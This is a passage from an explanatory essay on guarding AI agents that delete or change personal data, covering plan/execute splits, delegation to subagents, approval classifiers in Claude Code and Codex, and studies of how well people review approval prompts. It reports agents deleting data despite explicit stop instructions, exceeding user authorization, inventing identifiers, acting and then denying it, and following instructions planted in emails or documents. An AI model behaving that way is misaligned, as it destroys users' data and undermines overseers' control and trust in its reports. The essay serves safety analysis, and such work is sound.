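Caching also reduces the saving. A harness resends much of the same text to the model at every step, and for these two models Anthropic charges only 5% of the normal input price for text it can reuse from a recent request. If 90% of the execution input comes from this cache and the rest is billed at the rate for storing new text for five minutes, the job costs $5.56 on Opus alone and $3.38 with the split. Saving $2.18 per job matters to a company that runs thousands of them, but it is a poor reason for someone cleaning up one customer database to give the write credential to a weaker model.

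### Whether a cheaper model should execute

The argument for using two models is that deciding what to change is harder than changing it, and a stronger model decides better. Once the plan is complete, the executor needs little judgement. Execution also uses most of the tokens, so using a cheaper model there saves the most money. A strong planner with a cheap executor should therefore do almost as well as the strong model alone, at a much lower cost.

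Much of this is plausible for personal data. Merging the two Ana Ruiz entries takes one command, but finding out whether they are the same person may require searching years of messages. The assumption about tokens holds when the work is done record by record, but not when a single SQL statement makes the whole change. The argument depends most on the plan being complete, and in practice plans often leave something out.

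The database company DoltHub ran into this in 2025 while building an agent that imports files into a database. A colleague gave the agent a file about the first 43 US presidents and asked for one table with names, terms and parties. According to DoltHub's *Agentic Plan Execution*, the agent asked sensible questions and produced a reasonable-looking plan, then failed several times while executing it. Other files caused similar failures.

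DoltHub first had a model check each step and repeat it if it had failed, but this helped only with obvious errors. If the first step cleaned up the file in place and a bug deleted two presidents from it, repeating the step could not restore them. A subtle error in the first step might also go unnoticed until the fifth, and repeating the fifth step would not fix it.

DoltHub then rebuilt the process. The planner now writes goals, each with a test, and leaves the method to the executor. For each goal, a model writes a Python script, the harness runs it, and another model checks the result. Scripts write new files and leave the originals unchanged. If a goal fails, the harness restores the database to its state before the attempt and tries again, up to five times by default. After that, the planner uses the record of failures to write a new plan. This is one developer's account, it includes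 no success rates, and the restore step relies on features of DoltHub's own database. Still, it is a clear example of plans that a sensible reader would have approved but that failed.

Leaving the method open suits an import better than a deletion, because DoltHub can discard a failed import and start again from the untouched file. DoltHub's instruction that a script should continue when one row causes an error also suits imports better. A script that deletes people's records should stop at the first unexpected result, because it may mean that the selection rule was wrong.

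A further objection concerns who is acting when the damage occurs. A mistake in a plan is only text, and a person can still correct it. A mistake in execution may be permanent, and the model split gives that stage to the weaker model. (Strength is no guarantee either. PocketOS's agent ran on Anthropic's flagship model.)

Supporters of the split can reply that the executor should return to the planner whenever something unexpected happens. DoltHub's process does this after repeated failures, and Anthropic offers an "advisor" tool that lets the working model consult a second model partway through a task. But the executor has to recognize the unexpected event, and a weak model may explain it away. Ordinary code should make the check wherever it can, because comparing 412 with 40,000 in code doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

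A stronger reply is to use no model in the execution stage. The planner writes a script, a person or a test checks it, and the harness runs it exactly as written. In the cost example, a script of 10,000 output tokens from Opus would add 20 cents to the planning cost, for a total of about $1.40, far less than either arrangement in the table. The script will also do the same thing on the live data as on a test copy if the data are the same, but no one can guarantee that a model will.

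A script can only handle situations its author foresaw. It will delete 40,000 records just as it would 412 unless it contains a check that stops it. Scripts also cannot decide whether an email is personal or whether two notes about Ana describe the same person. For these judgments, a model can assess every record during the read-only phase and put its verdicts in the plan, which a script then carries out. This may use as many tokens as having the model execute the work, but a reviewer can catch a wrong verdict before it affects any data.

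### When a delegated task looks like the user's own request

Passing work from one agent to another also changes how the request looks to the receiving agent. In Claude Code, a main agent can pass part of a job to a subagent, which has its own context window. Suppose a user asks for help tidying their contacts. The main agent takes this to mean removing everyone they haven't written to since 2022, and it tells a subagent to delete 300 named entries. The subagent receives that instruction where a user's message would normally appear. Anthropic points out that the task therefore looks fully authorised within the subagent's context. A classifier given only the subagent's transcript would have a clear order and matching tool calls to assess, with no sign that the user never asked to delete anything.

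Anthropic runs its classifier before and after a subagent works. When the main agent delegates a task, the classifier can still compare the task with what the user wrote, and it can deny the delegation. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, in case text it read hijacked it. If this review finds a problem, the harness attaches a warning to the results and passes them on.

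For changes to stored data, the check at delegation matters far more than the check on return. A warning on return may keep the main agent from trusting contaminated results, but by then the 300 contacts are already gone. Anthropic's published error rates cover individual tool calls, so they don't show how often the classifier catches a bad delegation. Anthropic also warns developers that subagents inherit the main agent's mode if it is running with permissions bypassed or in auto mode, so delegating does not reliably reduce an agent's power.

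The same problem arises between a planner and an executor, even when their credentials differ. A planner that reads an inbox may copy a planted instruction into the plan as an ordinary step, such as "forward the March invoices to the accountant's new address". The executor then receives that step without the malicious email it came from. Claude Code has an optional setting that lets the user clear the planning context when approving a plan, which keeps the planted text away from the executor. Clearing the context doesn't remove a step already copied into the plan, and it discards any useful detail the planner didn't write down.

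Such steps can be easier to catch if the plan records where each one came from. A program can then hold back any step that came from a stranger's email, rather than from the user's request, until a person has looked at it.

### What controlled comparisons have found

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with versions that divided its work. The tests used a simulated customer-service benchmark with 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks, in which agents change bookings and orders under written rules, such as verifying the customer's identity and getting explicit confirmation before an irreversible transaction. In the single-agent version, the model's tool calls ran immediately. In the divided versions, a planner chose the next move, an actor proposed the tool call, and a verifier could reject it and ask for another. One of these versions also gave the verifier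 the rules.

Over 2,970 runs, dividing the work made little difference to how many tasks the agents completed. With GPT-OSS-20B, the single agent completed 22.7% of the airline tasks and the divided versions completed 25.3% and 23.3%. With the smaller GLM-4-9B, the single agent completed 28.7% and the divided versions completed 26.0% and 25.3%. Dividing the work brought no clear gain on the shop tasks either. The divided versions used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, which is the "tax" in the title.

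The safety results were discouraging too. Sah and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task without breaking a rule. The highest rate in any version was 5.3%, achieved by GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks with a planner and a verifier, up from 0.7% when it worked alone. On the shop tasks, GPT-OSS-20B's verifier caught 94.1% of the proposals that broke a rule, but the actor seldom found an acceptable alternative. Agents often broke the rules by inventing identifiers. When a customer hesitated to share personal details, an agent working alone looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted this as a real account.

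Sah and colleagues propose a check in ordinary code that rejects any identifier that has not appeared in an earlier tool result. An executor for personal data could apply a stricter version and accept only the record numbers in the plan.

These results count against the idea that giving one model three roles makes it safer, but they are weaker evidence about the arrangements people actually use. The same small model played every role, so the experiment did not test a strong planner with a cheap executor. The planner chose one move at a time and never produced a complete plan for anyone to approve. Both models failed most of the tasks in every version, and the paper acknowledges that much larger models may recover better from a rejection.

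In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied the user's role in planning and execution. They had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much the user took part in each stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good and the user stepped in where necessary during execution. But a plausible plan could also lead users to trust the agent when they should not have. DoltHub's plans similarly looked reasonable until they ran.

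Neither study gave the planner and the executor different credentials, so the case for separating their authority rests more on how access control works, and on incidents such as the one at PocketOS, than on experiments with agents. This evidence supports fairly well the narrow claim that a server will refuse a write from a read-only account. It doesn't show how often reviewers will approve a bad plan.

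## What decides that the agent must stop and ask

A person can only reject a bad deletion if the agent stops before making it, so something has to trigger the stop. The user can instruct the agent to ask first, which leaves the model to decide when to stop. The harness can apply a fixed rule, such as requiring approval for every call to a delete tool. Or a classifier can check each proposed action and block those it classifies as dangerous or unauthorised.

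### "Don't action until I tell you to"

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through a chat app. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting messages. Yue wrote on X that she told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on and she had to run to the computer to end the program.

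She says the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the summary that replaced the earlier conversation left out her instruction. That fits how compaction works, but it is her own diagnosis. The agent later told her that it remembered the rule and had broken it, but this is no better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession. Her orders to stop were also only text for the model to process, while ending the program worked because it didn't depend on the model.

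A similar weakness appeared in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent wiped a live database that held records of over 1,200 executives. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was using the agent to build an app. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent several times to change nothing without his permission. But the freeze existed only in the conversation, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete live data. Replit's chief executive afterwards announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which is a fix outside the model.

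### How often agents exceed their instructions

Yue and Lemkin had each stated a clear rule. Most requests leave the limits unstated, and several groups have tested what agents do then.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases of agents going beyond what a user had asked for and develops them into 286 short tasks. Each task has a list of actions that the user did not authorise. The agent can take those actions in the test environment but never needs them to finish the task, and a simulated user answers any questions it asks.

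In 6,864 runs with four recent models, agents took at least one unauthorised action 19.2% of the time. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, reasoning setting and harness. It was unrelated to how many tasks a combination finished (p = 0.99), and more reasoning barely changed the overall rate. In matched tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the unauthorised action would do direct harm and 20.8% of runs where it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

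Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from situations in which agents had already overstepped, so they go too far in inferring that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an overstep in one of them. They may also have missed some oversteps, since they counted only the actions on each task's list. No run lasted more than five minutes, so the experiment could not capture what happened to Yue's instruction.

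The wording of a request can greatly affect whether an agent oversteps. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested four coding agents on harmless requests with the permission checks switched off. Asked to tidy a folder containing some junk and the only copy of a live system's passwords, three of the four agents deleted the passwords. On 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the prompt stated what the user had consented to, but did so in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that passage. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. The effect was much weaker (2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6) when the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios, so the larger figures probably describe unusually sensitive cases.

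Across all 500 of their scenarios, Qu and colleagues found that the choice of agent product mattered more than the choice of model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent. They attribute the lower rate to OpenHands's policy of asking before it continues. This conflicts with results from Zhang and colleagues, who also tested OpenHands and found overall rates of 18.1% to 19.7% across their three harnesses.

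*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of tasks, because an agent that always asked would never overstep but would be useless. The agent should act in one version of each task, while a single change in the other, such as a contradiction in the request, means it should refuse or ask. The best of 17 models handled both versions correctly in only 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. They were no more careful when a task involved changing stored data than when it only involved looking up information. Some cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent acted and then claimed it hadn't. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but the more recent models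 in the Zhang experiment also overstepped.

Models show better judgement when asked about an action than when they carry it out. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models short scenarios. In one, the user asks for a downloads folder to be cleaned up, and the proposed action either moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. When judging a proposed action, every model was less willing to proceed if the action was irreversible. But when the models did the same tasks with tools, all ten asked the user less often than they had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked 47.5% of the time when judging and 4.2% of the time when using tools. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear.

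Pochampally also reports the best evidence for instructions. Three models given an explicit written rule about when to ask applied it correctly in 97.3% to 100% of cases, though those cases were short and the rule was clearly visible. Telling an agent exactly what it may delete is therefore worthwhile, even though the agent may lose the instruction during a long run.

### Fixed rules in the harness

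Compaction cannot remove a rule that the harness enforces. The difficulty is deciding in advance which actions the rule should cover.

In Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype in which the user and the agent write the plan together, the developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Mozannar and colleagues give the examples of uploading a file (always), clicking a button (maybe) and scrolling a page (never). The harness runs "never" actions without asking and requests the user's approval for "always" actions. For "maybe" actions, a language model decides whether the user needs to see them. A click can open the next page or empty the trash, so on many websites the fixed rule leaves the important decisions to a model.

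OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines a sandbox with an approval policy that determines when it must ask. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual preset lets the agent edit files and run commands in its working folder without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Under the stricter `untrusted` policy, Codex automatically runs only read operations known to be safe. The `never` policy removes the approval prompts but keeps the sandbox.

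This preset suits a software project better than a photo archive. Programmers usually keep code under version control, which stores earlier versions, so they can recover a deleted file. Codex checks for version control when it starts and recommends read-only access if the folder has none. If a user overrides that recommendation for a folder of family photos, the agent can delete them without asking.

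Codex has a separate rule for connected services such as a mail account. It always requires approval for a tool annotated as destructive, even if the tool is also annotated as read-only. This is a sensible precaution, but it relies on the tool's developer to label the tool correctly. If a tool that empties a mailbox lacks the annotation, this rule does not apply to it.

### When the deletion is inside a script

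Suppose the agent asks to run `python tidy_contacts.py`. Nothing in the command looks dangerous, but the script may contain `DELETE FROM contacts`. A rule that searches commands for risky words would let it run.

A rule that requires approval for every Python command would stop the script, but it would also stop every harmless command, and many users eventually switch such rules off. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command that began with `python` or `node`, which is almost the same as allowing everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff. One person's settings always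 allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

A rule against deletion works better when the database server enforces it, because an account without the `DELETE` permission cannot delete records, whatever the script is called. But the server cannot, for example, tell a correct merge of two contacts from a wrong one, because both arrive as ordinary edits and it has no record of what the user asked for. A classifier can at least compare the action with the request.

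### How auto mode reaches a decision

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "tidy my contacts", and the agent proposes a shell command that deletes 300 entries from a database. In auto mode, the harness first checks whether the action can skip the classifier. Reads and actions covered by the user's narrower allow rules can skip it. The harness ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, while auto mode is on.

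Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the classifier, because Anthropic assumes that the user can review them through version control. If the folder holds scanned letters or personal notes, there may be no earlier versions, and an overwrite could be permanent.

The command to delete 300 contacts goes to the classifier. The harness sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own comments or the results of those calls. Omitting the comments prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and omitting the results keeps out text planted in an email or web page. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when it also received the comments and results.

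Because of this omission, the classifier can miss mistakes in work on personal records. If the agent deletes contact 4817, the classifier can't check whether a search returned that number or the model invented it. It also can't read a query result showing that a deletion would affect 40,000 people when the user expected 412.

The classifier then decides in up to two stages. The first stage is fast and outputs only whether to block, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it allows the action, the harness runs the command. If it flags the action, the same model examines the same input again, this time reasoning step by step, and can overturn the block.

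Both stages use the same criteria. These include more than twenty types of action to block, a short list of exceptions, and rules for working out what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block this, and should also block an agent that picks the likelier of two people named Ana Ruiz.

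The criteria also require the classifier to evaluate what a script does if the agent writes it and then runs it. That should work when the script's text appears in an earlier tool call. It is likely to work less well for a script that was already on the disk, because the classifier does not receive the contents of files the agent has read.

The session continues after a block. The harness gives the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the harness prompts the user, or ends the run if no user is connected.

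### Recognising danger but misjudging consent

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overeager actions. The fast stage alone needlessly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. Adding the second stage reduced needless blocks to 0.4% of the ordinary calls but increased missed overeager actions to 17%.

The 17% is a rough estimate based on about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. None of the published figures separate out work on personal data.

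In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. The equivalent with contacts would be a user approving the deletion of 12 duplicates in the morning and the agent deleting 300 more in the afternoon. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

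This weakness is a problem for deletion, because whether a deletion is right usually depends on whether the user consented to it. The same command to delete those 300 people's records is correct if the user asked for it, but a serious error if the user asked only to see them.

Anthropic has since added "hard denies", actions that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. Sending secrets outside the organisation is one, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies, and permanent deletion of customer records is an obvious candidate. The classifier would then only have to recognise the deletion, without also judging consent. Some deletions could still get through, because the classifier is a model and can make mistakes.

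### A reviewer that receives more of the evidence

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is Auto-review, in which a second agent considers requests that would otherwise go to the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this agent receives more of the session than Anthropic's classifier does.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it reviews | Shell commands, web requests, connected services and file changes outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox, and tool calls that need approval |
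| What it receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | These, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of tool calls |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then the user decides | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn, then the turn ends |
| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% of tool calls | 0.9% of the actions reviewed |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

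Codex's reviewer receives the tool results, so it can check whether contact 4817 came from a search, and it can occasionally run read-only checks of its own. But misleading text in those results, or in the agent's account of its work, can also reach the reviewer. Nobody has tested the two systems on the same overeager actions, and OpenAI's synthetic cases may be easier or harder than Anthropic's real ones, so the last row of the table does not show which system is safer.

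Auto-review greatly reduces interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Under manual approval, a person would have had to decide on the other 720, but the reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found another way forward after four of the denials, which left three questions for a person.

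The 9,280 actions received no review, which is reasonable only if the sandbox contains nothing that would be harmful to lose. If the address book is a file in the working folder, the agent can delete it without review. Auto-review can also handle calls to tools marked as destructive, so "always requires approval" may mean approval by another model.

### The current defaults

In March 2026 Claude Code still asked the user for approval by default. Since 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. On 22 October Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, which also affects people who don't use coding tools. When Anthropic announced the August change, Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in. Anthropic plans to change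 their default too, and says it will email Enterprise administrators first.

Anthropic justifies the change partly by citing a study in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

According to Codex's documentation from May 2026, approval requests go to the user by default, with Auto-review as an option. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August, so its error rates may have changed.

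### A rule for permanent deletion

A fixed rule should require a person's approval before any deletion that would leave the owner without a copy they can restore. Neither the agent nor a classifier should be able to waive this rule. A classifier is still useful for adding stops where no simple rule separates good actions from bad ones, such as before an unexpected email to a stranger.

The rule should depend on the effect of the action, and software outside the model should enforce it. In a customer database, the agent's account can have permission to fill in the `deleted_at` column but not to delete rows. A separate service, with its own credential, removes the marked rows after someone approves. Gmail offers programs a level of access that lets them move messages to the trash but not permanently delete them immediately. If a service doesn't separate these permissions, the harness has to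 hold the credential and block calls that delete data permanently. Overwrites need the same treatment unless the system keeps the old values.

The number of interruptions depends mainly on how the agent groups its work. The sports club that wants to delete 412 former members could get 412 prompts, or one prompt with a complete list. If its agent marks records throughout the week and asks on Friday, the club handles about 52 approvals a year, however many records are involved. A company that must act on individual erasure requests can group them by day and still meet the one-month limit.

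A badly worded request can force the agent to interrupt the user again. When Pochampally answered "yes" to agents' simple permission questions, the agents went ahead 97.5% of the time. The rate fell to 75% when the question also asked for information, because "yes" didn't supply it. A request for permission to delete should therefore contain only one question.

Waiting for approval usually does little harm, since the agent can hide the records marked for deletion and continue with other work. But some jobs can't proceed until the data is deleted. For example, moving photos to a trash folder on the same disk doesn't free any space on a full laptop, so an agent that needs to delete them at midnight has to wait until the owner wakes up.

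## How well people review what they are asked to approve

The case for making an agent ask a person before a permanent deletion has three premises:

1. Nobody can correct a permanent deletion afterwards.
2. The owner of the data knows what the records mean, and an agent often can't learn this from the records alone.
3. An owner who sees the request will notice if the deletion is a mistake.

If all of these claims are true, the agent should ask. A permanent deletion, by definition, can't be corrected. The claim about owners mostly holds for someone's own inbox, but less well in a company, where the engineer who answers the prompt may know nothing about the customers on the list. The claim that people notice mistakes is the most doubtful, and several groups tested it in 2026.

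Nobody notices every mistake, so that claim is literally false. But the argument still works if the person catches enough of the mistakes that other safeguards miss to justify the interruption.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

The largest controlled experiment comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 with the announcement of Claude Code's new default. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.)

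Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many actions stop paying close attention to them.

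The testers also did badly by the weaker standard. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of those. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

An owner might well do better than the testers, who risked nothing of their own. People probably read more carefully when a prompt concerns their own photos. The testers also lacked the knowledge of the data that an owner is assumed to have, so the experiment did not test whether people use it to catch mistakes. The secretary of a sports club, for example, needs no technical skill to spot a current committee member on a list of people to delete, whereas recognising a dangerous shell command takes such skill.

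The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Anthropic also sells the product that did best in the comparison, which it published to support a change it was making. Even so, careful owners would have to do several times better than these testers before anyone could rely on their approval alone.

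### Approval rates in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from the 93% it reported in March. Sixty-two percent of users have turned off the permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users review commands carefully or approve them by reflex, because if 1% of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

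The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual commands. But a programmer may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different design, and nobody has counted how many of the rejected plans contained an error. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies that involved a plan, but people's ability to correct such an action once it was visible didn't improve to the same degree. A plan may therefore help more by steering the agent than by helping people catch its mistakes.

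Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

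That comparison is closer to work on live personal data than the tester study is, but it isn't a fair one. Users chose their own mode, and people who keep the prompts on may do so because they work on live systems, where mistakes are more serious. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the 2.4% would be lower without auto mode being any safer. Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may also never have reached a person, since many users have written rules that let broad classes of commands run without a prompt. The figures show that manual approval doesn't reliably prevent serious harm, but not that it is more than twice as dangerous as auto mode.

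Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Its March article is consistent with this, saying that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. The tester study doesn't conflict with either, because it measured people clicking through a stream of prompts rather than someone examining three important changes a week. But it gives no catch rate for careful reviewers, so it doesn't show how much the advice would help.

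### Reviewers who are looking for threats

People catch far more threats when they expect them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a timed browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two in three threats. Players knew there were threats, and about 34% of the commands were dangerous, whereas very few are in ordinary work.

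The players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands, including one that clears out old build files, which they blocked 45% of the time. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking at most one in five safe commands. The players were volunteers under artificial time pressure, so the overall rates may not apply to real work, and comparisons within the game are more useful. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of commands that reached beyond the task, for example by reading a file of passwords.

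Players did worst on `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script a project has stored under the name "analyze". They approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside server. To notice the problem, they had to connect the log to the command themselves.

In practice, approval prompts often leave out the evidence users need to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and the files they work on, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

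### An assistant that does more than the user asked

Most of these studies involve programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people who work outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated personal assistant through one day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, including permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

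One group decided on every action. For another group, a model allowed eight routine actions and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, for people to decide. The last group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as deleting things or spending money.

| | Person decides everything | Model screens first | Person sets rules first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
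| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Permanent deletion approved when prompted | 12 of 34 | 16 of 44 | 17 of 29 |
| Unrequested actions blocked overall | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Fewer prompts did not lead to better review. The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was waiting for an answer, and then they usually approved the action. Their high approval rate doesn't show that writing rules made them careless, because it covers only the actions they had chosen to see. Yan treats this part of the analysis as exploratory.

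Approving an unrequested action is also not always a mistake. Someone might be glad that the assistant thought of travel insurance, and the timesheets in the study weren't real. But some people approved actions that went against their own answers to questions about similar actions, given before the simulated day began. In the rule-setting group, there were 56 cases where someone who had answered "never" was later asked to approve the matching action, and they approved it in 24. The study didn't record why, and they may have had good reasons for changing their minds.

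People in all three groups felt about equally in control, although the amount of protection differed. An organisation therefore can't judge its approval process by asking approvers how in control they feel.

### Checks that raise confidence more than accuracy

Even people who try to check can check the wrong things. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked work that agents had done for them. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though they found the defects much more often on some than on others.

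A clearer display can make reviewers more confident in the wrong answers they accept. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether an agent's finished answers were correct. The participants were right 72.9% of the time with the ordinary log of the agent's steps and 77.1% of the time with a new display that listed the task's requirements, marked each one with a tick or a cross, and set out the agent's assumptions. That gain is negligible in such a small group. They found errors faster with the new display, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the log. A green tick beside "412 records verified" in a deletion request could likewise make a reviewer more confident in approving a mistaken deletion.

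An earlier study in the same paper shows why an approval request shouldn't rely on the agent's own account. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

Review is even harder when an attacker has hijacked the agent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of the 303 participants noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

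### Showing the consequence of an action

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A note planted in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the individual invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains the invoices they wanted to keep private.

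In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) use this example to introduce an experiment on what an approval request should show. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned each to one of four interfaces. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The second and third interfaces each added information to the one before, and the fourth rearranged the same facts around the action's consequence.

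| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

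In the invoice example, the last interface quoted the user's restriction and stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. It highlighted the earlier steps that supported this statement and let the reviewer open them. It left the reviewer to decide whether sending the file would break the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether arranging that information around the consequence also helped. After adjustment for differences between tasks and participants, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with that arrangement than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Only 20 people used each interface, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert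 than most users do. Even so, people with the best interface approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

Reviewers may trust a summary of consequences even when it is wrong. The volunteers saw only correct summaries, so the study did not test this. In a separate test without people, the software that would produce the summaries identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. Hossain and colleagues recommend linking every statement to evidence that the reviewer can open, and marking where evidence is missing. They also propose a study in which some summaries are deliberately wrong, because it is not yet known how often reviewers would notice.

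### What remains of the argument

These experiments show that asking people for approval doesn't ensure that they notice a mistake. People may still often notice one if the request makes it visible, they know the records, and they don't answer such requests all day. The interface experiment is evidence that making the mistake visible helps. It is plausible that knowing the records also helps, but this is largely untested because Anthropic's testers, Yan's participants and Hossain's volunteers were all reviewing somebody else's data or an invented scenario.

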